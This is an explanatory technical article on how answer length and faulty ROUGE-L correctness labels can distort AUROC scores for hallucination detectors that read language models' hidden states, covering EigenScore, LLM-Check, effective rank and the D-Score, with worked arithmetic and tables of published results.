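# Answer length and faulty correctness labels in tests of hallucination detectors that read a model's internal states

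## How a hallucination detector is scored

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers call the text a hallucination when it is fluent but false. A hallucination detector scores each of a model's answers, and the score should be higher when the answer is wrong. Some detectors use the wording of the answer or the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. Internal-state detectors use hidden states or attention maps, which are numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Attention maps determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A system with a reliable detector could hold back a doubtful answer, warn the user or look the matter up.

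Researchers rank detectors by how well their scores separate right answers from wrong ones. This requires knowing which answers are right, and because there are thousands to mark, researchers use a program. For years the usual program counted the words an answer shared with a short reference answer in the dataset. This method marks many long correct answers as wrong, so a detector whose score just rises with answer length looks better than it is. Since 2024, several research groups have asked how much of the reported progress comes from these marking errors.

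### From question to AUROC

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) includes an example that contains all the parts of a test. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the dataset's only reference answer is "1813". The model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813."

The detector turns this sentence, or the model's computations while writing it, into a number, without access to the reference answer. Separately, a labelling rule compares the sentence with the reference answer and gives it a correctness label, right or wrong, without access to the detector's number. The experimenters repeat this for a set of questions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew 400 test questions from each of five datasets, including TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions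 about Wikipedia passages) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google). Janiak and colleagues drew between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of three datasets.

The last step is to compare the detector's scores with the correctness labels. Most papers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it is still the primary measure in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector gives three right answers the scores 1, 2 and 4, and two wrong answers the scores 3 and 5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer (the exception is 3 against 4), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector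 gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a cut-off above which an answer counts as a hallucination.

In a *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues averaged AUROC over 30 combinations of model and task. Their method, semantic entropy, scored 0.790, and the three methods they compared it with scored between 0.687 and 0.698. That lead of about 0.1 was a main result of the paper.

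### What the scores measure

Perplexity is the simplest of the common detectors. It uses the probability p that the model gave to each token of its answer, given everything before it. For an answer of L tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p ).

If every token had probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2; if every token had probability 0.1, it is 10. The probability of a whole answer is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks with each added token. Without the division by L, a long answer would look uncertain merely for being long. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) pointed out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this may not always be a defect, because longer answers might really be more uncertain when the goal is to match a short reference answer, as on TriviaQA. They meant this as advice on when to divide by length, but it is also an early hint of the trouble with the labels, since length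 does help to predict the mark when an answer must match a reference of one or two words.

Semantic entropy, introduced in the same paper, is computed by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy of the groups. This entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over different meanings. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, which a second language model checks. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings, which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

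Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to compute semantic entropy, then one more at a low temperature (a setting that makes the model favor its most likely words). They labeled only this last answer for correctness, so the score and the label come from different texts. They also limited their claim to confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. A model that repeats the same false answer ten times has low semantic entropy.

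Other detectors use the model's hidden states. Each token has a hidden state at every layer, a vector that typically holds thousands of numbers. EigenScore, from the 2024 paper INSIDE by Chen and colleagues, takes one vector from each of several sampled answers and measures how widely the vectors spread. The assumption is that a model's answers vary more when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The single-pass log-determinant score applies a similar measure of spread to the tokens of one answer. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the hidden states occupy. None of these three scores requires training.

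A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict from hidden states whether an answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the final hidden state and found that it did worse on questions from a dataset it had not been trained on. A probe needs labelled answers to learn from, so the labelling rule affects both its training and its test. If the rule marks long answers as wrong, the probe can learn to detect length and then get credit for it in the test. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, trained two versions of their probes, one on word-overlap labels and one on labels from another language model.

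### The arithmetic of ROUGE-L

The word-overlap measure behind most of these labels is ROUGE-L, which dates from 2004 and was a tool for grading summaries. It starts from the longest common subsequence of the answer and the reference: the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, gaps allowed. Let that list have c words, the answer n words and the reference k words. Then

- precision = c/n, the share of the answer that matches;
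- recall = c/k, the share of the reference that the answer covers;
- F1 = 2c/(n + k), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Papers on hallucination detection normally use F1. Computing AUROC requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong, so these papers also need a threshold for counting an answer as correct. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3.

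The Austen sentence has twelve words, and only "1813" matches the reference. Precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/13, about 0.15, so a correct answer gets the label "wrong". If the model had written "It was written in 1813", F1 would have been 2/6, about 0.33, and the answer would have passed. With one more non-matching word, F1 would have dropped to 2/7, about 0.29, and the answer would have failed.

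If a correct answer of n words contains a one-word reference, its F1 is 2/(n + 1), which exceeds the 0.3 threshold only when the answer has five words or fewer. With a two-word reference, the limit is eleven words. An answer of twelve words or more therefore can't pass against a reference of one or two words, even if it is correct. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most reference answers in the usual question-answering datasets have only one or two words. The models' answers are often much longer. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters, perhaps sixteen words.

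With references this short, the label works almost like a length cut-off, although a short answer that shares no word with the reference still fails. Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's most frequent error was penalizing correct but wordy answers.

According to Santilli and colleagues, researchers adopted overlap measures for question answering when they trained each system on the relevant dataset, so it learned to answer in that dataset's format. A chat model without this training answers in sentences. A prompt with a few sample answers in the right format helps only partly.

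Word overlap can also mark a wrong answer as correct. For example, a model answers "23 episodes" when asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* has, and the reference answer is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5, which is above the 0.3 threshold for counting an answer as correct.

| Model's answer | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | In fact | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
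| It was written in 1813 | 1813 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | right | right |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 1813 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 | right | wrong |
| 1811, 1812 or 1813 | 1813 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | evasive | right |
| Elevation | Relief | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | wrong | right |

(The fourth row answers a question about what a topographic map shows, where Janiak and colleagues accept either word.)

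In the example with five answers, suppose the right answer with score 4 is a full sentence and ROUGE-L marks it as wrong. The answers labelled right now have scores 1 and 2, those labelled wrong have 3, 4 and 5, and AUROC rises from 0.83 to a perfect 1, although the detector has not changed. If the mislabelled sentence is instead the one with score 1, AUROC drops to 0.5, the value for chance. Faulty labels can therefore raise or lower AUROC, depending on the scores the detector gives to the mislabelled answers, which are mostly long.

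Lowering the ROUGE-L threshold lets more long correct answers pass, but it also lets more wrong answers pass. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people mark 900 answers from three models and searched for the thresholds that agreed best with those marks. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, with the lowest for Mistral-7B, whose answers were longer. An answer that contains a one-word reference can be up to 27 words long and still pass at 0.07, or up to 65 words long at 0.03. But with thresholds this low, almost any shared word is enough to pass. For Mistral-7B, 83 of the 89 remaining labeling errors were wrong answers that passed.

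Recall is a better candidate, because n does not appear in its formula. The Austen sentence has a recall of 1 at any length. Santilli and colleagues used recall with a threshold of 1, so every word of the reference must appear in the answer, in order. But recall does not penalize extra words, so a model can list several answers and be marked correct if one of them fits. "1811, 1812 or 1813" has full recall, and so does "certainly not 1813", even though it rejects the correct answer.

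Some metrics similar to ROUGE-L do worse on short references. Ielanskyi and colleagues noticed that the standard code for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, returns zero if either text has fewer than two words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, returns zero if either has fewer than four. Both metrics therefore count every answer as wrong on a dataset of one-word references.

### Labels from other models

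Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning rather than shared words. A neural network turns the answer and the reference into vectors, and the label depends on the cosine of the angle between them. SentenceBERT makes one vector for each whole text. BERTScore makes one for each token, pairs every token with its closest match in the other text, and then computes precision, recall and F1 much as ROUGE does. These methods can treat "elevation" and "relief" as similar. But the experimenter still has to pick a threshold, and a twelve-word sentence is still a different kind of text from a bare year. AlignScore instead uses a network trained on tasks such as entailment and fact verification to estimate whether one text supports another.

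An LLM judge is a language model that is given the question, the reference and the answer, and told to mark the answer. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to say, yes or no, whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. A judge needs no threshold, and in principle it passes the Austen sentence at any length. In most comparisons, judges have agreed with human annotators more closely than word overlap has.

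Researchers who use a judge must also decide how to count refusals to answer. Janiak and colleagues gave their judge three options (correct, incorrect, refuse) and counted refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a graph-based detector, also has its judge sort answers three ways, but groups refusals with the correct answers. This choice can affect many labels. When Janiak and colleagues tested a Llama model on NQ-Open with sample answers in the prompt, it refused 692 of 3,610 questions, nearly a fifth.

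A test must also specify how the judge treats true information that the reference lacks. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if any claim in it goes beyond the reference. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. The Austen sentence names the author, which "1813" does not support, so a strict judge of faithfulness would mark it as a hallucination. With a faithfulness-style prompt, the judge GPT-5.4 made 111 errors on 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, and 110 of them were rejections of answers that people accepted. A prompt that distinguished claims missing from the reference from claims that contradict it cut the errors to 33, split fairly evenly between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. In another test, the researchers deleted the extra material from answers,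 and the share of correct answers rejected under the faithfulness-style prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Because extra material makes an answer longer, a careless prompt can bring back the link between length and label that the judge was supposed to remove.

A detector that is itself a language model giving verdicts can also make the same errors as a language model that labels the test answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which deals with answers based on retrieved documents, found that such detectors look better than they are when the test labels also come from a language model. A score computed from hidden states is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't use a second model's opinion of the answer.

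### Which papers used which label

Ielanskyi and colleagues surveyed fourteen papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 on. Eleven of them tested on question answering. Five of the eleven took their correctness labels from ROUGE, either alone or with a learned similarity score. Another five, all from 2024, used an LLM judge, and two of these also used a word-overlap F1 score. The remaining paper used word-overlap F1 alone.

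Thresholds differ even among papers that share a measure. The table below covers the work of Kuhn, Farquhar and Chen and their colleagues, along with four other papers that proposed or tested detectors on short-answer questions: Duan and colleagues (2024), Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), Yin and colleagues (2024), and Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*. The rules come from the papers or from the surveys by Santilli, Valjakka and their colleagues. The last column follows from the formula 2/(n + 1).

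| Paper | Label | Threshold | Longest answer that can pass ROUGE-L against a one-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L | above 0.3 | 5 words |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L | above 0.3 | 5 words |
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L or embedding similarity | above 0.5 | 2 words |
| Chen and colleagues (INSIDE) | ROUGE-L; embedding similarity | above 0.5; above 0.9 | 2 words |
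| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L | at least 0.5 | 3 words |
| Aichberger and colleagues | ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 | several, from 0.1 to 1.0 | 19 words down to 1 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | GPT-4 as judge, for sentence-length answers | none | does not apply |

The surveys do not always agree with the papers. Santilli and colleagues list Kuhn's threshold as 0.5, but the paper has 0.3. They also list thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 for Qiu and Miikkulainen, while Valjakka and colleagues list only 0.3. The answer "23 episodes" scores exactly 0.5, so it is wrong under Chen's rule, which requires a score above 0.5, and right under Yin's, which requires at least 0.5.

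Newer papers have been moving to judges. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes an internal-state detector, calls string matching unreliable and has GPT-4o mark each answer against the reference. *CHORD* cites label noise from ROUGE-L as its reason for using a judge. The log-determinant scores came before this shift. When Chen and colleagues introduced EigenScore, one of their two rules for a correct answer was a ROUGE-L above 0.5. The correct answer "It was 1813" fails that rule when the reference is "1813".

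## The log-determinant detectors of 2024 and how length enters them

EigenScore and the single-pass log-determinant score both use a determinant to measure the spread of hidden-state vectors. The inner products of every pair of vectors form a square table called the Gram matrix. Its determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped (a box that may lean) whose edges are the vectors. For two unit vectors at an angle with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 1 for perpendicular vectors, 0.75 for a cosine of 0.5 and 0 for identical vectors. The determinant is also the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

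### The two scores as first published

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, defined EigenScore over K sampled answers as

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI).

Σ is a K × K matrix of inner products between the embeddings of the K answers, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant. In the experiments K was 10 and α was 0.001. Each embedding is the hidden state of the answer's last token in the model's middle layer. Without α, two identical answers would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Chen and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, but their formula subtracts the mean of each embedding's own coordinates, whereas a covariance across answers would subtract the mean of the ten embeddings. When all ten answers are identical, Σ + αI therefore has one large eigenvalue and nine equal to α.

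When the ten answers agree, their embeddings nearly coincide and most eigenvalues are close to zero, but the eigenvalues grow when the answers differ in meaning. Chen and colleagues expected hidden states to keep more of the meaning than words or token probabilities do, so that two phrasings of one answer would lie close together. They noted that for normally distributed data, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix gives the entropy, up to a factor and a constant. Before computing the score, they clip extreme activations in the next-to-last layer because they suspect that these activations make a model repeat the same false answer. In their tests, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012.

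Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues introduced the single-pass score in *LLM-Check*. They pass the prompt and the answer through a model once and collect the hidden states of all m tokens at one layer as the columns of a matrix H. Their Hidden Score is

(1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of H, the square roots of the eigenvalues of HᵀH. This matrix has a row and a column for every token, so it grows with the text. Sriramanan and colleagues divide by m to remove what they call the "explicit dependence on input-length". The m tokens include those of the prompt.

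They observe that a model that hallucinates in one answer often gives the true version in another. They infer that the model is sensitive to false statements in a text, and that this sensitivity changes how the tokens' hidden states relate to one another. A hallucinated text should then have a larger determinant than a truthful one. Because the method only reads a finished text, an open model such as Llama 2 can also score answers from GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public. Computing the score at all 32 layers took 2.72 seconds per example, compared with 97.64 seconds for EigenScore, which requires extra sampling.

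*LLM-Check* contains a second log-determinant, the Attention Score. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an attention map has zeros above its diagonal, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the weight of a token's attention to itself, and the Attention Score is the mean logarithm of these entries.

### EigenScore's original results

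Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with three models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, on four question-answering datasets. The model answers with a passage to read in CoQA (7,983 questions) and SQuAD (5,928), and without one in TriviaQA (9,960) and NQ (3,610). They ran every test under both labelling rules, ROUGE-L above 0.5 and embedding similarity above 0.9.

The strongest competing method in most of these tests was lexical similarity, the average ROUGE-L between pairs of sampled answers. Low similarity suggests a hallucination. The table gives AUROC under both labelling rules.

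| Model | Dataset | Perplexity, ROUGE-L labels | Lexical similarity, ROUGE-L labels | EigenScore, ROUGE-L labels | Lexical similarity, embedding labels | EigenScore, embedding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | CoQA | 0.683 | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| LLaMA-7B | SQuAD | 0.600 | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| LLaMA-7B | NQ | 0.747 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| LLaMA-7B | TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.827 |
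| LLaMA-13B | CoQA | 0.662 | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| LLaMA-13B | SQuAD | 0.617 | 0.791 | 0.839 | 0.774 | 0.838 |
| LLaMA-13B | NQ | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.749 | 0.782 |
| LLaMA-13B | TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| OPT-6.7B | CoQA | 0.635 | 0.740 | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.765 |
| OPT-6.7B | SQuAD | 0.693 | 0.740 | 0.808 | 0.728 | 0.817 |
| OPT-6.7B | NQ | 0.770 | 0.743 | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
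| OPT-6.7B | TriviaQA | 0.820 | 0.797 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.803 |

EigenScore has the highest AUROC on CoQA, SQuAD and NQ, but perplexity beats it on TriviaQA with all three models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's short answers, mostly one or two words, for which a simple average of token confidence works well. The same result would also be expected if part of EigenScore's advantage came from differences in answer length, since TriviaQA answers vary little in length.

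EigenScore's average lead over lexical similarity is 0.025 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.044 with embedding labels, and it is larger with embedding labels in all twelve rows. The lead grows almost entirely because lexical similarity scores 0.012 to 0.030 lower with embedding labels, while EigenScore changes by at most 0.010. A likely reason is that lexical similarity is itself a ROUGE-L measure and shares some of its errors with ROUGE-L labels. So using ROUGE-L labels did not favor EigenScore over lexical similarity. This doesn't rule out length bias in the labels, because a full sentence may also fall short of a 0.9 similarity with a bare name or year.

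Chen and colleagues also varied the correctness labels for LLaMA-7B on CoQA. In an appendix, they used exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference.

| Rule for a correct answer | Lexical similarity | EigenScore | EigenScore's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.006 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.030 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.7 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.042 |
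| Exact match | 0.761 | 0.830 | 0.069 |
| Embedding similarity above 0.7 | 0.728 | 0.759 | 0.031 |
| Embedding similarity above 0.8 | 0.739 | 0.772 | 0.033 |
| Embedding similarity above 0.9 | 0.748 | 0.804 | 0.056 |

At the threshold of 0.3, which Kuhn and colleagues had used, the lead nearly disappears. Chen and colleagues concluded from the upward trend that detectors do better under a more rigorous measure of correctness. Length could also explain the trend, because a higher ROUGE-L threshold also limits length more strictly. With a three-word reference, the longest answer that can pass has 16 words at 0.3, 8 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.7, and exact match allows no extra words. A detector that follows length would therefore improve as the threshold rises, even if it had no information about truth. The results fit both explanations, and a length baseline would have helped to separate them.

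Chen and colleagues didn't compare their detector with answer length alone. Their main comparison covered perplexity, lexical similarity, length-normalized entropy and an energy score borrowed from image classification. An appendix added semantic entropy and two other methods that compare sampled answers. They knew that length affects token probabilities, and gave this as the reason for dividing by the number of tokens in perplexity.

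### LLM-Check's original results

Sriramanan and colleagues used no automatic overlap labels. In FAVA-Annotation, human annotators marked each false or unsupported stretch of text in a set of passages, and the test used 167 passages with errors and 167 without. RAGTruth has the same kind of human annotations, and the test used its summaries of news articles, which several models wrote. The SelfCheckGPT dataset has 1,908 annotated sentences from Wikipedia-style passages. The fourth test used 500 texts from FAVA's training data. A language model had inserted errors on purpose in half of them, so the labels come from how the texts were made.

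The usual criticism of ROUGE labels therefore does not apply to the original results of *LLM-Check*, but those results are modest for the Hidden Score. The table gives AUROC with Llama-2-7B as the model that reads the text.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Best other method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation | human annotators | 0.584 | 0.723 | EigenScore, 0.590 |
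| RAGTruth, summaries by Llama-2-7B | human annotators | 0.541 | 0.542 | token entropy, 0.540 |
| RAGTruth, summaries by four other models | human annotators | 0.572 | 0.583 | windowed token entropy, 0.546 |
| FAVA training data | inserted errors | 0.514 | 0.696 | windowed token entropy, 0.770 |

The Hidden Score did slightly worse than EigenScore on FAVA-Annotation and was close to chance on the inserted errors. With 334 passages, an AUROC of 0.584 has a standard error of about 0.03. Sriramanan and colleagues also reported the best of the 32 layers for each test, which raises the results somewhat, although the Hidden Score changed little from layer to layer. It did best on passages with invented content, with an AUROC of 0.805 on 120 samples. Sriramanan and colleagues reported the Attention Score but no Hidden Score for the SelfCheckGPT sentences.

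Human labels remove one way length can distort a test, but they leave another. Sriramanan and colleagues counted a passage as hallucinated if it contained any marked error, and a longer passage has more chances to contain one. If every sentence had a 10% chance of an error, independently of the others, 19% of two-sentence passages and 65% of ten-sentence passages would count as hallucinated. Length would then predict the labels even though they are correct, because longer passages really do contain errors more often. A detector could still score well by measuring length alone, and *LLM-Check* has no length baseline to show how well.

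Sriramanan and colleagues criticized the ROUGE-L labels in *INSIDE* because an answer can gain several hallucinated words without much change in its ROUGE-L score, so wrong answers are labeled correct. They didn't mention the error that later studies found most often, which is that correct answers are labeled wrong because they are long.

### Dividing by the number of tokens

The division by m in the Hidden Score looks as if it should make texts of different lengths comparable. It does so only under a condition that rarely holds. One can build up a Gram determinant token by token. The first token contributes its squared size. Each later token multiplies the result by its squared distance from the span of the earlier ones, which is the set of all vectors that one can make by scaling and adding them. Writing rₜ for this distance (for the first token, its size),

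(1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (1/m) Σ log rₜ².

So the division turns a sum over tokens into an average. The average is independent of length only if late tokens contribute as much as early ones. But the span of the preceding tokens' vectors grows with every token, and a vector's distance from a span cannot increase when the span grows. If the tokens are otherwise alike, late tokens contribute less and the average falls as the text gets longer.

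In an artificial example that shows the size of the effect, every hidden state is a unit vector and any two have a cosine of 0.5. All tokens are alike, and nothing in the vectors depends on whether the text is true. The squared distances are 1, 0.75, 0.67, 0.625 and so on, approaching 0.5. The determinant for m tokens is 0.5^(m−1) × (m + 1)/2, which gives the second column of the table. The other columns show two related scores for the same vectors.

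| Tokens (m) | Mean log-determinant | Effective rank | Collision entropy divided by log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.14 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | −0.45 | 5.3 | 0.49 |
| 50 | −0.61 | 13.5 | 0.34 |
| 100 | −0.65 | 19.4 | 0.29 |

The mean log-determinant falls towards log 0.5, or −0.69, as the answer gets longer, and most of the drop comes in the first ten tokens, the range in which short answers differ in length. Including the prompt, as *LLM-Check* does, reduces the effect of length. In this example, answers of 5 and 25 tokens differ by 0.23 when scored alone, but only by 0.05 after a prompt of 20 tokens.

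Real hidden states also differ in size and direction between positions, so the average could rise with length in some models. Janiak and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured weak correlations with length, negative for a Llama model and positive for a Mistral model. The algebra shows that the division doesn't guarantee independence from length, but not whether the average rises or falls with length in a given model.

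The Attention Score has a similar problem. A token's attention weights on itself and earlier tokens add up to one. If every token spread its attention evenly, the jth token would give itself a weight of 1/j, and the mean logarithm of these weights would be about −1.5 for 10 tokens and −3.6 for 100. Actual attention is far from even, but a later token still divides the same total among more tokens.

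An experiment by Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, fits this account of the Hidden Score, although they designed it for another purpose. They wrote answers from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and damaged them in several ways. They simulated incoherence by repeating the sentence with different numbers, which makes the text longer, and incompleteness by cutting the sentence short. They passed the texts through Llama 3.1-8B and tried to tell damaged answers from correct ones using the Hidden Score and the matrix entropy, which is the logarithm of effective rank.

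| Damage, all question types together | Effect on length | Hidden Score, AUROC | Matrix entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated with different numbers | longer | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Cut short | shorter | 0.83 | 0.39 |

The best AUROC at any layer was 0.03, which means that the repeated texts nearly always had lower Hidden Scores than the correct answers. The Hidden Score fell for longer texts and rose for shorter ones, while matrix entropy did the reverse, as in the artificial example. Length alone could produce this pattern, though Yeats and colleagues concluded that different statistics respond to different kinds of hallucination. The experiment doesn't isolate length, because repetition also adds tokens that resemble earlier ones, which lowers the determinant further.

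The same paper has some evidence for a signal beyond length. When only the number in the sentence was wrong, which left the length nearly unchanged, the Hidden Score reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.92 on multiplication questions and 0.66 to 0.69 on questions about the year of an event. On counting questions it was near chance. When Yeats and colleagues pooled the three kinds of question, the best AUROC was only 0.57, because the scores differed more between kinds of question than between right and wrong answers.

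### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in 2007, and *The Illusion of Progress* adapted it as a detector. From the eigenvalues λ of the hidden states' covariance matrix, Janiak and colleagues compute each eigenvalue's share p = λ/Σλ, and then

effective rank = exp( −Σ p log p ).

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 5 if it spreads equally over five.

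The effective rank of an answer with m tokens can't exceed m, because the hidden states have at most m nonzero eigenvalues and the entropy of m shares is at most log m. An answer of four tokens therefore has an effective rank of at most 4, however uncertain the model was, while a sentence of 25 tokens can have a much higher one. This limit doesn't force longer answers to score higher, but Janiak and colleagues found strong positive correlations between score and length in both of their models.

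Researchers disagree on whether a low or a high effective rank signals a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues suggested that a low rank may mean that the model is ignoring parts of its input, and so hallucinating. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, argued the opposite, that a high rank reflects many competing meanings. Their matrix also differs, holding the last-token embeddings of several sampled answers, optionally from several layers, so its size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. They use singular values where Janiak and colleagues use eigenvalues. With ROUGE-L labels at a threshold of 0.5, their version averaged 0.764, 0.755 and 0.777 on three models, against 0.762, 0.752 and 0.771 for EigenScore. Those gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues did not include a length baseline.

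An obvious fix is to divide the score by its upper limit. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) do this in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*. They use collision entropy, a relative of the usual entropy that equals −log Σp². They point out that it grows with the number of tokens T and has a maximum of log T, so they divide it by log T and describe the resulting detector as length-normalized. The division puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score still depends on length. In the last column of the table of artificial vectors, the normalized entropy falls from 0.68 for 2 tokens to 0.34 for 50. The entropy of these vectors grows more slowly than its maximum, so the division overcorrects and gives longer texts lower scores.

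### The D-Score of 2026

A newer detector, introduced in *D-Score* by Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), counts directions outright. The D-Score is the number of singular values of one text's hidden states that are at least σ₁/τ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a tolerance that the experimenter chooses. If the singular values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and τ = 3, the D-Score is 3.

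They argue that a false statement may conflict with something the model represents internally, and that the conflict adds directions to the hidden states. They prove a simple version, in which the D-Score rises by at least q if the conflict adds q directions that are at right angles to the existing ones, strong enough to pass the cut-off, and no stronger than σ₁. The proof doesn't depend on what the directions stand for, so a true sentence on a new subject would raise the score in the same way if it added directions of the same kind.

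Raimondi and colleagues tested the D-Score on the human labels of FAVA-Annotation and RAGTruth, against the Hidden Score.

| Dataset | Model | Hidden Score | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation | Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 |
| FAVA-Annotation | Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 |
| FAVA-Annotation | Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.550 | 0.615 |
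| RAGTruth | Vicuna-7B | 0.519 | 0.602 |

The D-Score has the highest score in all six rows, though again with the best layer for each model. It reached 0.725 on a smaller set of 118 samples, which excluded the hallucinations that Llama-3-8B failed to recognize when asked directly. The paper presents this as support for the idea of an internal conflict.

The D-Score can't exceed the number of tokens, and the D-Score paper acknowledges that long, diverse or complex texts could raise it without any hallucination. The paper recommends calibrating the detector separately for texts of different lengths. It also lists reporting results by length as future work, which would show whether the score partly reflects differences in text length and complexity within the datasets.

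For the artificial vectors with a cosine of 0.5 and τ = 10, the D-Score equals the number of tokens in every text of up to 99 tokens. Both datasets count a text as hallucinated if it contains at least one error, so longer texts are more likely to get that label. The D-Score could therefore beat the Hidden Score simply because it rises with length, while the Hidden Score, which is divided by m, does not. The token counts of the 334 FAVA passages would be enough for a first test of this hypothesis.

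### Length in EigenScore

EigenScore's matrix is K × K, ten by ten in the original experiments, whether the answers have two words or fifty. The limits on token matrices therefore don't apply, and length can affect the score only through the embeddings. Yet Janiak and colleagues measured strong positive correlations between EigenScore and length in both of their models. The worked cases in *INSIDE* suggest a hypothesis about why.

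Answers with identical wording have identical embeddings, so if the ten answers contain only u different wordings, at least 10 − u eigenvalues equal α = 0.001. The scores printed in the paper fit base-10 logarithms, so each of these eigenvalues contributes log(0.001)/10, or −0.3, to the score. In all eleven cases that Chen and colleagues print for LLaMA-7B on NQ, five of which are in the table, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of different wordings. The detector flags a hallucination when the score is above −1.74.

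| Question | Sampled answers | Different wordings | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the most Stanley Cups? | "the detroit red wings" every time | 1 | −2.63 |
| Who did the United States win its independence from? | "britain", "england", "great britain" | 3 | −2.23 |
| Who said "I will not go quietly into the night"? | five different people | 6 | −1.61 |
| When did they stop saying Mass in Latin? | 1969 in nine answers, 1965 in one | 6 | −1.59 |
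| Where does the Highway of Heroes start and end? | full clauses, mostly with different places | 9 | −1.05 |

Nine of the ten answers to the question about Mass in Latin give the same year, but some are just "1969" and two are much longer, such as "1969 when the second vatican council was held". The score is slightly higher than for the quotation, where the model named five different people. Meaning has some influence, because a new wording with nearly the same embedding adds only a small eigenvalue. For example, writing "Robert F Kennedy" both with and without a period after the F added an eigenvalue of just 0.005. But the logarithm compresses the differences between eigenvalues, so a change in wording can raise the score almost as much as a change of answer.

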